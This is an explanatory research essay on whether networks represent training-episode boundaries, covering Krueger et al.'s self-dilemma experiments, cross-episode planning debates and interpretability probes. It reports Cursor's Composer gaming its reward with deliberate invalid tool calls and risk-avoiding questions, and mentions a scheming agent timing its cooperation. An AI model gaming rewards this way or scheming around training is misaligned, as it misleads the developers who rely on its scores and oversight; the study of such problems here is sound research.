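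Cursor continually trains a coding model that people are already using. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from people using the model, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new version. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

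In a comparison with users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

Users typically react within an hour of an edit, and the update follows a few hours later. A bug that appears a month later can't affect the update that the edit contributed to. Even if training goes on indefinitely, each edit gets credit only for what happens in a short period after it. Jackson and colleagues expect that period to grow as agents work for hours without a user's input.

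The model's output could also determine whether an attempt counted. The software originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written.

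Each version of the model also affects the data for the next one. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) discusses how a model can change which tasks people bring to it, within and across conversations. If users stop asking for difficult edits after a few failures, the next version will get easier work and better scores. Whether training rewards a model for causing this shift depends on the algorithm, and researchers have studied that question in a much simpler setting.

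### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner will change its own future inputs to improve its performance. Designers usually want a news recommender to improve its predictions only by learning what its readers like, but it could also do so by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

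Their test for reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did before, and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which made each step its own episode, so a myopic agent should defect.

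With REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. The benefit of earlier cooperation averages to zero in the update, like the 10 that Carlsmith's agent can carry over from the day before. The loss from cooperating remains, so the updates push the agents towards defection.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks the agents by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still trained with a discount of 0, but large populations now often cooperated, particularly when T was small. As in Carlsmith's StarCraft example, selection favored agents whose earlier moves had left them in a good position.

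To check whether the longer interval was responsible, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying step with an outer round of REINFORCE that maximized the sum of the last T rewards. These agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, so it must also have favoured cooperation in some other way.

For example, suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0, and then one defects. It earns 1/2, and the algorithm copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original defector plays against its own earlier defection and earns −1/2, while the copy earns 1/2 and replaces the original. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, so cooperation can spread again. The algorithm uses only one reward, but an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so that reward partly reflects its earlier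 behaviour.

A supervised learning test gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers, and a bad prediction of one made the other easier to predict on the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, while large groups trained with population-based training often did.

### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Q-learning produced cooperation without selection between agents. In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time, even though the discount factor was 0.

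The agent usually takes the action with the higher average reward so far, but on 10 percent of steps it picks at random. Let x be the share of its cooperative moves that came straight after cooperation, and y the share of its defections that did. The reward table then gives the averages

Q(cooperate) = 0 × x − 1 × (1 − x) = x − 1

Q(defect) = ½ × y − ½ × (1 − y) = y − ½

Cooperation has a higher average than defection when x − y is greater than ½. If successive moves were independent, x and y would be equal, and defection's average would be higher by ½. But if the agent tends to repeat its previous move, x can exceed y by enough to favor cooperation. For example, when x is 0.95 and y is 0.3, cooperation averages −0.05 and defection averages −0.2.

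This correlation comes from changes in which action the agent prefers, since the random moves are independent of one another and can't produce it alone. While the agent prefers to cooperate, an occasional random defection earns ½ and raises the average for defecting. Eventually that average exceeds the average for cooperating, and the agent defects again. Because this defection follows another, it earns −½. The average for defecting falls, and the agent returns to cooperating. Its defections therefore come in clusters, and the two averages stay close together.

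The reported numbers fit this account. Let d be the share of steps on which the agent defects, and k the share on which it switches from cooperating to defecting. In the long run it switches back equally often, so x = 1 − k/(1 − d) and y = k/d. Setting the averages equal gives k = d(1 − d)/2, and both then equal −d/2. Krueger and colleagues found both hovering around −0.07, which implies that the agent defected on about 14 percent of steps and cooperated on about 86 percent.

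The effect was fragile. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. All 10 had a favourable start, with one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −½ and a first step that counted as following cooperation. Agents without such a start always learned to defect. Agents that learned to cooperate kept doing so in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

Later work on this question has been mostly theoretical, and the studies below don't repeat the original experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn action values when rewards depend on the policy itself. They proved that if such an agent keeps exploring every action but explores less and less over time, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all the best available given that policy. In the dilemma against a past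 self, the only such policy is to defect. Krueger and colleagues' agents never reduced their exploration, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but their cooperation was also an unstable balance between two nearly equal averages. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies the same kind of problem with a different type of agent.

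*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learners playing each other can learn a cooperative strategy under broad conditions. The proof covers a game between agents, not one agent playing against its own past.

### Swapping the environments

Krueger and colleagues also tried to restore the boundary, using a method called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in a separate copy of the environment, and every learner moves to the next copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next.

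In the two simple tests, swapping agents between environments reduced cooperation under population-based training to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With Q-learning, no swapped agent cooperated most of the time. Swapping meant that the previous move in each environment came from another learner, which weakened the correlation that had made cooperation seem rewarding.

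Context swapping failed in a simulated news service where a recommender predicted which articles users would click. Showing people a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who were interested in what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies grew different from one another, so what worked for one group of users might not work for another.

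The same difficulty would arise with a product like Composer. A company could rotate several versions among groups of users, but the groups would already differ, and people would carry their habits from one version to the next.

### Would an agent plan past a messy boundary?

Krueger and colleagues' experiments show which behaviour an algorithm rewards. A September 2019 discussion addressed the further question of what a network might learn when its training rewards only the current episode. It began under Wei Dai's (2019) post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, which is about AI systems that only answer questions.

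Wei Dai expected gradient descent to stop a network from optimizing for reward in later episodes. A network that plans ahead probably has some weights that control how far ahead it plans. If it gives up reward in this episode to gain more in the next, the gradient will shift those weights towards a shorter horizon until the network optimizes only for reward in the current episode.

Evan Hubinger disagreed, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the discount factor applies to each step within an episode, and no separate factor applies between episodes. He thought that an agent with a "messy episode boundary", whose actions in one episode can affect the next, would most naturally keep discounting the same way after the boundary.

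Suppose the coin agent's maze doesn't fully reset between runs. On its last move, the agent can either take one coin or leave it and find two coins ten moves into the next run. If it applies a discount factor of 0.99 per move across the boundary, the two coins are worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.8, so it leaves the coin. Leaving the coin lowers the current run's return by 1, so the update pushes against that choice, as Wei Dai predicted.

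How the network responds depends on which behaviors weight changes can alter separately. If they can weaken planning across the boundary without affecting other planning, the network should lose the habit. But if a single internal discount governs all its planning, a shorter horizon would also stop it from crossing the maze for a large pile of coins in the third minute. It would then lose far more than one coin, so the longer horizon could persist. To behave differently only at the end, the network would need some way to detect that the end was near.

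Wei Dai's argument also requires the choice to come up in training. If the agent could leave a coin only once in a thousand runs, it would lose an average of a thousandth of a coin per run to the habit, so the pressure against the habit would be weak. When the reset is complete, the agent loses nothing to the habit, so there is no pressure against it.

Wei Dai suggested setting the discount within the episode to 0 as well. That suits a system that only has to give one answer, but an agent in a maze needs to plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues' results also show that a discount of 0 isn't enough with some algorithms.

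Both sides assumed an algorithm that gives no credit across episodes, but it can be hard to verify that an algorithm meets this condition. Another participant, Ofer, imagined an algorithm that replaces all the weights with random ones whenever an episode fails and otherwise leaves them alone. Each update uses only one episode, but over a long run the weights most likely to survive are those that keep succeeding, including any that produce behavior that prepares for later episodes. Ofer later agreed that this argument doesn't carry over to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms. Paul Christiano replied that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimize reward within each episode, at least roughly, but saw no mechanical way to check this for an arbitrary algorithm.

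The REINFORCE result is some evidence for Wei Dai's view, since gradient updates removed cooperation when it reduced immediate reward. But each agent consisted of a single number that set its probability of defecting. The agents had no planning within an episode that could carry over into the next, so the experiment couldn't test Hubinger's prediction. A proper test would first train an agent on long episodes that require planning, then let some of its actions affect the next episode, and measure how long it keeps giving up immediate reward for later reward.

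## What could an episode boundary inside a network be?

Several different things inside a network could mark the end of an episode or track its approach:

- a feature that responds to an end marker in the input
- a reset, after which earlier information no longer affects the computation
- a variable for the time remaining
- a cutoff in planning, so that predicted consequences past some point do not affect the choice
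- factual knowledge that training comes in episodes

A network can have any of these without the others, so each needs its own test. Each can also be present in a network whose goals don't depend on the boundary.

### One coin or five

Suppose the coin agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with one coin two steps to the left and five coins six steps to the right. Every run lasts nine steps, but a gate holds the agent in place for the first zero to seven steps, with each delay equally likely. The agent therefore has between two and nine steps left when it can move. It never has time for both sides, because going left and then crossing to the five coins takes ten steps.

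The agent should go right if it has six or more steps left. With two to five, it can't reach the five coins in time, so it should go left. The corridor looks the same in both cases.

An agent that tracks the time gets five coins in half of its runs and one coin in the other half, an average of 3. An agent that doesn't track the time does best by always going right, which earns five coins in half of its runs and none in the rest, an average of 2.5. The difference of half a coin per run creates training pressure to develop an internal clock.

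Now suppose the gate always opens at once. The agent should then always go right, so it no longer needs a clock, even though the runs still end after nine steps and the training software still stops the return there. The agent needed a clock before only because its best action depended on the time remaining, not because episodes ended.

### A response to an end marker

Suppose the agent's memory carries over between runs and a light flashes whenever a run ends. The agent can count the steps it spends behind the gate, but it has to restart the count after each flash. A feature would be an internal end marker if it activated at the flash and changed what the agent did next.

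To test this, a researcher could switch the feature on while the agent is waiting. Suppose they do so after four steps, and the gate opens one step later. The agent has four steps left, but its restarted count implies eight, so it should go right and get nothing. If it still goes left, it must be keeping time some other way.

Such a feature doesn't limit the agent's goals to a single episode. An agent that wants as many coins as possible over all runs has the same reason to restart its count as one that cares only about the current run. Duan and colleagues' maze agent receives a flag at the end of every episode, though its return covers the whole trial, which contains multiple episodes.

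### A reset

A network has a reset if nothing from before the boundary affects its computation afterwards. Researchers can test for this by changing what happened in an earlier run while keeping all the later input the same. If the reset is complete, the network's later activations and choices should not change.

Designers can build a reset into the network's calculations. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) does this for training sequences that contain parts of several episodes, so that the memory restarts wherever one episode gives way to another. A network can also learn to reset itself. *Mamba* (2023) describes a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. In a simple version, the memory after each step is

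hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where hₜ₋₁ is the old memory, xₜ is the new input, and gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from that input. When gₜ is 1, none of the old memory remains. When it is 0.9, a tenth remains, so a learned reset can be partial.

A reset would restart the corridor agent's count, but the task only requires setting that one number back to zero. The agent could keep everything else it remembers.

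Forgetting earlier runs also doesn't stop an agent from working for later ones, because a reset leaves the weights unchanged. If training had rewarded the agent for leaving coins where it could collect them in the next run, it would leave them there in every run, even with no memory of earlier runs.

### A clock

A network has a clock if its activations contain the time remaining and its choices depend on that value. When the corridor agent has four steps left, a researcher could overwrite the value with eight and check whether the agent goes right.

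Pardo and colleagues explain why a time limit can make a clock necessary. Standing in the corridor with eight steps left is a different state from standing there with four, because the same moves have different results. They describe a task with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the environment. Each move takes the agent to the next copy, and any move from the last copy ends the episode. An agent that doesn't know the time can't tell which copy it is in. If the limit never varies, knowing the time elapsed is enough, and an agent with memory can count the steps itself.

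In their simplest example, the agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. It should jump on the last step. Jumping three steps too early gives a total reward of 1 − 3 = −2. If the limit is ten steps, an agent without a clock does best by never jumping.

Pardo and colleagues also gave PPO the remaining time as an extra input on simulated robot tasks. Performance improved on many of them, especially when the discount factor was 1. In runs of 300 steps, Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, but only when it had this input. The move gained distance, and the resulting fall came too late to count against it.

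The dive could come from an agent whose objective ignores everything after the episode ends. It could also come from one whose objective is to travel as far as possible over all its runs, since the simulator stands Hopper up again for the next run.

Training can benefit from a clock even when the finished policy doesn't need one. In a small grid with two goals and a limit of three moves, the best policy is to head for the nearest goal if it can be reached in time from the starting cell, and otherwise stay put. But Q-learning without a clock learned to always head for the nearest goal, even when it was out of reach. The algorithm averaged over visits to the same cell with different amounts of time left, so cells that were too far away seemed valuable.

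In any task with a time limit, knowing the time helps an agent estimate value. If a balanced pole earns 1 per step, the best way to balance it hardly depends on the time, but the remaining return falls from 1,000 to 0 over a run of 1,000 steps. The agent's value estimate followed this decline when the time was an input, but stayed near a constant average when it wasn't. In networks where the policy and the value estimate share layers, a probe might therefore find a representation of the time that affects only the value estimate.

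Many agents do well without a clock. Pardo and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that the agent may rarely reach the time limit, that a small discount factor may make the end unimportant, or that the agent may be able to tell roughly how much time has passed from something in its input, such as the distance covered. The corridor agent can use its position this way once it starts moving. If it is one step to the right, it should keep going right, because it would have gone left if time had been short.

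An agent can create such a clue for itself. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents to watch an interval of up to 1.7 seconds between two flashes and then wait for the same length of time. An agent with memory developed an internal counter, whose activity rose during the first interval and fell during the second. An agent without memory also learned the task, though less accurately. It moved its gaze along a fixed path across the screen and used its position on the path to tell the time, so a researcher would have to move its gaze to change its estimate of how much time had passed.

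Language models are often poor at tracking their own limits. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports that models estimating the length of a long context tended to repeat certain values, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens, and did better when the input included a recent count. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models partway through tasks how much more of their budget they would need. The models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all 20 combinations of model and task. On runs that eventually failed, they still mostly predicted success after using 60 percent of the budget. After training, a small model's estimated ranges contained the true amount at most 47 percent of the time.

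Designers can give an agent its remaining token count. In *ContextBudget* (2026), the scaffold gives a search agent this count so that the agent can compress earlier material and work past the token limit.

### A cutoff in planning

A planning network chooses actions by predicting what they will lead to. It has a cutoff if changes to its predictions past some point don't affect its choice, but similar changes before that point do. When the corridor agent has four steps left, a researcher could raise its prediction for the right-hand side from 5 coins to 100. Those coins are six steps away, so an agent that plans only to the end of the run should still go left. If the researcher instead makes it predict 100 coins three steps to the right, it should go right.

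The agent could behave perfectly without any such cutoff. Training might teach it the rule "go right if at least six steps remain, otherwise go left". It would then track how many steps remain but make no predictions about coins that the researcher could change.

A cutoff can also result from limited foresight. Suppose the gate opens at once, but the agent can plan only five moves ahead. It sees one coin on the left and nothing on the right, so it goes left, even though it would prefer the five coins that lie farther to the right. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an effective planning window as the shortest lookahead that guarantees the best choices, which is six moves here. If someone told the agent about the five coins, it would go right, which shows that its preferences extend further than its planning.

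Designers sometimes shorten an agent's planning horizon because errors in long predictions can make its choices worse when it has learned an inaccurate model of its environment. *POMRL* (2022) distinguishes the discount factor used for planning from the one used to judge the results, and finds that the best planning horizon gets longer as the agent gathers more data. A researcher who mistook that horizon for the limit of the agent's goals would conclude that more data had changed those goals.

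### Knowledge that training comes in episodes

Nothing about training a network only in the corridor would lead it to represent facts about training. A language model controlling the agent might have learned from its pretraining data that developers score behaviour in episodes, and it might have processed text stating that these runs last nine steps. This information counts as knowledge of the boundary if the model can use it to draw conclusions and choose actions.

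A researcher could test this by making the model believe that runs last 15 steps, either by steering or by training it on false documents. If the gate opens after three steps, the model should conclude that it has 12 left and can visit both sides. It would collect the single coin and then run out of time on the way to the other five.

Knowing about the boundary is especially useful to a model whose goals extend beyond it. Carlsmith's schemer needs to understand training to decide when to cooperate and when to stop. Finding this knowledge inside a model would therefore not be evidence that its goals end with the episode.

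### Why a constant discount has no edge

A constant discount factor doesn't give a network an episode boundary, because the weights on future rewards never drop to zero. With γ at 0.99, each step's weight is 99 percent of the one before it, however far ahead the step is. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.366, and one 101 steps away has a weight of 0.362.

People often summarize a discount by its effective horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ at 0.99, this is 100 steps, because the weights add up to 100, as they would if the next 100 rewards counted in full and the rest were ignored. However, the first 100 steps contain only about 63 percent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the weight, which gives 299 steps for a fraction of 5 percent and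 459 for 1 percent. With a truly finite horizon, all later weights are exactly zero. White gets this kind of cutoff by setting the discount to 0 on one particular transition.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had an effective horizon far shorter than its episodes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts it at about three minutes, in games that could last more than 45. When the developers continued training with longer horizons, up to between 6 and 12 minutes, the agent won more often. They lengthened the horizon by changing the discount, and each episode still ended when the game did.

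A discount can't replace the corridor agent's clock either. The discounted return is γ for the coin on the left and 5γ⁵ for the five coins on the right, so the right is worth more whenever γ is above about 0.67. That comparison is the same with eight steps left as with four, so a discount alone never makes the agent switch sides when time is short.

An agent's choice also doesn't necessarily reveal how far ahead it looks. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a total value of 50γ − 50γ², where γ is the discount factor. The agent takes that branch only at intermediate values of γ, so a very short-sighted agent and a very far-sighted one both go left.

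Interpreting the discount factor γ as a probability also shows why discounting has no sharp cutoff. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) and *Reinforcement Learning* both treat γ as the probability that the episode continues at each step. Under this interpretation, the number of steps already taken doesn't help the agent predict how many remain. With γ at 0.99, it can expect about 100 more steps at the start, and about 100 more if the episode is still running after 500.

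If the agent doesn't know the risk that the episode will end at each step, every step it survives suggests that the risk is low, so the end seems further off the longer the episode lasts. Under one common assumption about this uncertainty, the weight on a reward t steps away becomes 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant.

### A boundary made of probabilities

A network might also have to work out from its input whether a new stretch has begun. A changepoint is an abrupt change in the process that generates the data. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method for estimating how long ago the last one occurred. The method represents the boundary as a probability distribution over the possible ages of the current stretch and updates that distribution with each new observation.

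The method starts from a hazard function, the probability that a stretch ends at a given age if it has lasted that long:

H(τ) = P(length = τ) / P(length ≥ τ)

For the corridor agent's nine-step runs, the hazard is 0 for the first eight steps and 1 at the ninth. If runs were equally likely to last one, two, three or four steps, the hazard would rise from 1/4 to 1/3 to 1/2 to 1. A constant discount corresponds to a hazard that is the same at every step.

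Suppose the hazard is 0.1, meaning a 10 percent chance that a new stretch has just begun. The next observation would have a probability of 0.01 if the old stretch were continuing and 0.5 if a new one had begun. The old stretch gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the new one gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability of a new stretch rises to 0.05/0.059, or about 85 percent. If the observation had a probability of 0.3 under the old stretch, the probability of a new stretch would be about 16 percent. Adams and MacKay applied the method to measurements from drilling a well, and the estimated age dropped to zero where the readings shifted abruptly between layers of rock.

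In a network that works this way, the boundary doesn't fall at a single step, so a probe trained to label each step "new episode" or "same episode" would impose a sharper boundary than the network represents. A researcher could test for this kind of representation by raising the network's internal probability of a recent changepoint and checking whether its predictions then rely less on older observations. The network's goals might still extend past the boundary, since an agent that wants coins over all time also needs to notice when the maze has changed.

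Some systems set episode boundaries with an added rule. *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that divides a language model's input wherever a token is much more surprising than recent ones, then adjusts the divisions to keep related material together. In podcast transcripts, the resulting segments correlated with the events people perceived. But the rule that turns surprise into a boundary is in the added software, and the model can still retrieve earlier segments.

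### When would a sharp boundary pay?

Someone could object that training builds whatever improves the score, so a network should learn a sharp episode boundary if one helps, even if nothing in the input marks the boundary.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, provide good evidence for this. They trained several kinds of network to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. Each sequence was divided into segments that worked like series of flips of a biased coin, with a new bias for each segment. The input never showed where a segment began.

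Old flips are misleading after the coin changes. Suppose the last coin gave nine 1s in ten flips. A standard estimator adds half a 1 and half a 0 to the counts, so it gives another 1 a probability of 9.5/11, or 0.86. If a new coin has just replaced the old one, 0 and 1 are equally likely on average, and this prediction has an expected loss of 1.07. Discarding the old counts gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

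When all segments had the same length, the networks reliably learned where the changes came without a marker, and predicted as well as an algorithm that was told their locations. When the lengths were random, the networks closely matched the best possible predictors, which average over many possible boundaries. So the networks learned a sharp boundary only when they could predict where it would be.

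The objection is therefore right about what networks can learn. Training favors a sharp boundary if the network can tell where it falls, behaving differently on each side improves the score, and the situation is common enough to affect learning.

The point where the software stops adding up rewards doesn't usually meet these conditions by itself. The networks in Genewein and colleagues' experiment learned where the coin changed because the change affected their predictions. If the corridor gate always opens at once, the return ends just as regularly, at nine steps, but the agent gains nothing by learning where it ends.

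The point where the return ends would matter if the agent had to choose between rewards on either side of it. Suppose the designers stop counting coins after nine steps but let each run continue for another nine, and a door closes behind the agent once it chooses a side. If the gate opens four steps before the cutoff, going left earns one coin before the cutoff, while going right earns five after it, which don't count. Training now pushes the agent to go left, and to do so reliably it has to keep track of the steps, because nothing in the corridor marks the cutoff.

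Here the two goals lead to different moves. An agent that wants coins over the whole run should go right, so learning to go left would be some evidence that later coins don't affect an agent's choice. That evidence would be weaker if the agent understood its training, as with refusing to trade coins now for coins later. But designers usually reset the environment when they stop counting rewards, so ordinary training seldom offers this choice.

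## What have experiments found inside networks?

A limited search of arXiv found no study that directly tests for a training-episode boundary inside a network. Researchers have looked for related quantities, including spans of time mentioned in a text, words a model will write later, an agent's next moves and the number of tokens left in a response. Probes can read all of these from activations to some degree, but it is often less clear that the network uses them. None of them marks the point where training stops assigning credit.

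### Spans of time in a text

In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how language models represent the length of time a prompt describes. They used seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma2-2B and Pythia-12B.

They first trained probes to tell short time spans from long ones. Some sentences stated the time, saying that a household should put money into savings either "this afternoon" or "in five years". Others only implied it, describing a household that was either covering seasonal utility costs or developing an estate plan. At the best layer of every model, the probes were at least 98.8 percent accurate. With shuffled labels, they did no better than chance.

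Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, which places every sentence somewhere on a line from short to long. Gupta and Shenk used this line to compare ten spans, from one day to 500 years. The sentences were identical apart from the time. In one set, a family was waiting for a child to be born tomorrow, next week, in a decade or even in five hundred years. The average positions roughly followed

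position = a × log(days) + b

where a and b are constants for each layer. On this scale, a year and a decade are as far apart as a decade and a century. R², the share of the variation in position that the formula explains, averaged between 0.905 for Pythia-12B and 0.954 for Qwen3-14B.

These values are weaker evidence for a logarithm than they seem. The ten spans are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so numbering them from 1 to 10 matches their logarithms with an R² of 0.99. A network that represented only the order of the spans would fit the formula nearly as well. Gupta and Shenk also fitted a model based on order alone, but the two models are hard to distinguish with ten points spaced like this.

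More importantly for episodes, the spans are those of the situation described in the prompt. A model given a prompt about a birth in five hundred years can represent that span even if nothing so far away affects its choices. Gupta and Shenk call the quantity "temporal horizon", but they did not measure how far into the future consequences still affect the model's own choices. If a language model controlled the coin agent and its prompt mentioned ten minutes, a probe like theirs would probably detect a short span whether the model's choices depended on coins collected in those ten minutes or at any time.

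### Why decoding a quantity does not show that a network uses it

Suppose a small network has two activations, 3 for the agent's position and 7 for the time remaining, and computes its score for turning right as

2 × 3 + 0 × 7 = 6

A probe can read the time perfectly from the second activation, but the network gives that activation no weight, so changing it from 7 to 70 leaves the score at 6. Real networks carry forward a lot of information from their input, much of which later layers may not use.

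To test whether models use the span, Gupta and Shenk ran each model on a sentence with a short span and copied in part of the activations from a sentence with a long one. They copied only the component along the direction that separates the two kinds of sentence on average. This changed the next-token probabilities in six of the models. The change had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and they could not tell whether that model uses a different direction or the experiment had a fault.

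They then looked at individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. They ranked the heads by how accurately a probe could read the span from each head's output, and again by how much the model's output changed when they replaced the head's activations. For sentences that named the time, the top ten heads in the two rankings had no overlap in six models and one head in common in the seventh. For sentences that implied the time, the two top tens shared at most three heads.

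Chance alone would produce roughly this little overlap, since Gemma2-2B has 208 heads and two random sets of ten would share about half a head on average. Across all the heads, probe accuracy correlated positively but weakly with the measures of causal effect, at between 0.04 and 0.31 for sentences that named the time. How well a head encodes the span is therefore a poor guide to whether the model relies on that head. One reason may be that the information is almost everywhere, since probes reached 93 to 98 percent accuracy on the median head.

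Much of the causal effect came from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. In the Qwen and Llama models, at least 72 percent of the MLPs had an effect above Gupta and Shenk's threshold, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the attention heads. A researcher who probed attention heads and found a signal that tracks when an episode will end could likewise pick out heads that have almost no effect on what the agent does.

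### How far ahead models prepare their words

An agent that prepares for something after a boundary has to compute something about it beforehand. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested how far ahead a language model does such computation as it writes, using probes trained to predict the token the model would write a given number of steps later. On general text, accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

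In rhyming couplets, probes at the line break predicted the second line's rhyming word, about eight tokens later, far better than probes had predicted tokens eight steps ahead in general text. For example, if the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". However, "fright" is already in the prompt. If the network copies information about that word to the line break, a probe there will succeed even if the network never uses the copy.

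Ma and Rui tested this by replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that rhymed differently. At the best layer, Gemma-3-27B then ended its line with the other rhyme 63 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Probes had worked at the line break in all three models, even though the models produced the rhyme in different ways.

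In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as planning for a later word only if it meets two conditions. The feature must point towards that word, and suppressing it early must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a first line ending in "grab it". Earlier research had found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same prompt. Gemma finished with "habit", but no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word.

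The same small model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it wrote a formula containing the factor (n + 2), and a feature for the "2" was active well before the formula began. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model started a recursive calculation instead and got the answer wrong.

### An alternative to probes

A probe is itself a trained model, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* argues that its score can reflect its own capacity and the difficulty of the target as well as what the activations contain. The paper therefore measures mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the main experiments, a compression network turns all the activations from the prompt into one of 256 codes, and the final activations for each later token into one of 64. The mutual information between the two codes is

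I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs at all. If the codes are unrelated, the fraction is always 1 and the sum is zero. If each side has two equally common codes that always occur in matching pairs, the sum is log 2, or about 0.69.

The results depended on the task. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's activations carried about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, the model reads the connections in a network of points and writes a route to the goal. There, the information stayed high along the route. On short routes, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second point to visit than about the first, which fits working backwards from the goal. They also carried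 about 7.6 times as much information about a correct route the model did not write as about a dead end of the same length.

The difference may be due to how the designers divided the training data as well as to the task. They joined the grammar sentences into one long stream and cut it at random points for training. Each path-finding example stood alone, and only its answer counted towards the loss.

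Like a probe, mutual information cannot show whether a network uses the information it contains. Activations from the prompt and activations at a later token can share information because both depend on the same input, even if changing the earlier ones would not alter the answer. The paper uses mutual information only for comparisons within one experiment, not as a direct measure of planning.

### The break between paragraphs

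Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, studied a visible boundary, the blank line a model writes between paragraphs. They saved the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the blank line and tried to recover the next paragraph from them. In one method, they inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a summary vector, which a separate model turned into text.

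They scored the results by similarity to the paragraph that the original model wrote:

| What the paragraph came from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations inserted into a copy | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| The linear map | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |

The activations at the blank line were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens of the next paragraph. They conveyed its topic better than its details. The linear map produced a paragraph in the same field as the real one, or a related field, 76 percent of the time. The two paragraphs shared at least basic details in 57 percent of cases, but shared details with some supporting facts in only 3 percent. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the start of the response, they got little beyond the document's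 general subject.

They also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics. The text produced from the copied activations had an average similarity to the next topic of 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it, and 0.65 after it. This looks like a sharp internal boundary, but the method probably exaggerates it, because activations from the middle of a paragraph will tend to make the copy finish that paragraph first, even if they also contain information about the next one.

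Among these studies of text, this result comes closest to showing an internal boundary, but the boundary is a paragraph break, which training does not treat as an end. In pretraining, losses in the next paragraph still shape the computation before the break. In reinforcement learning on whole responses, all paragraphs share the same reward.

### Moves in a grid

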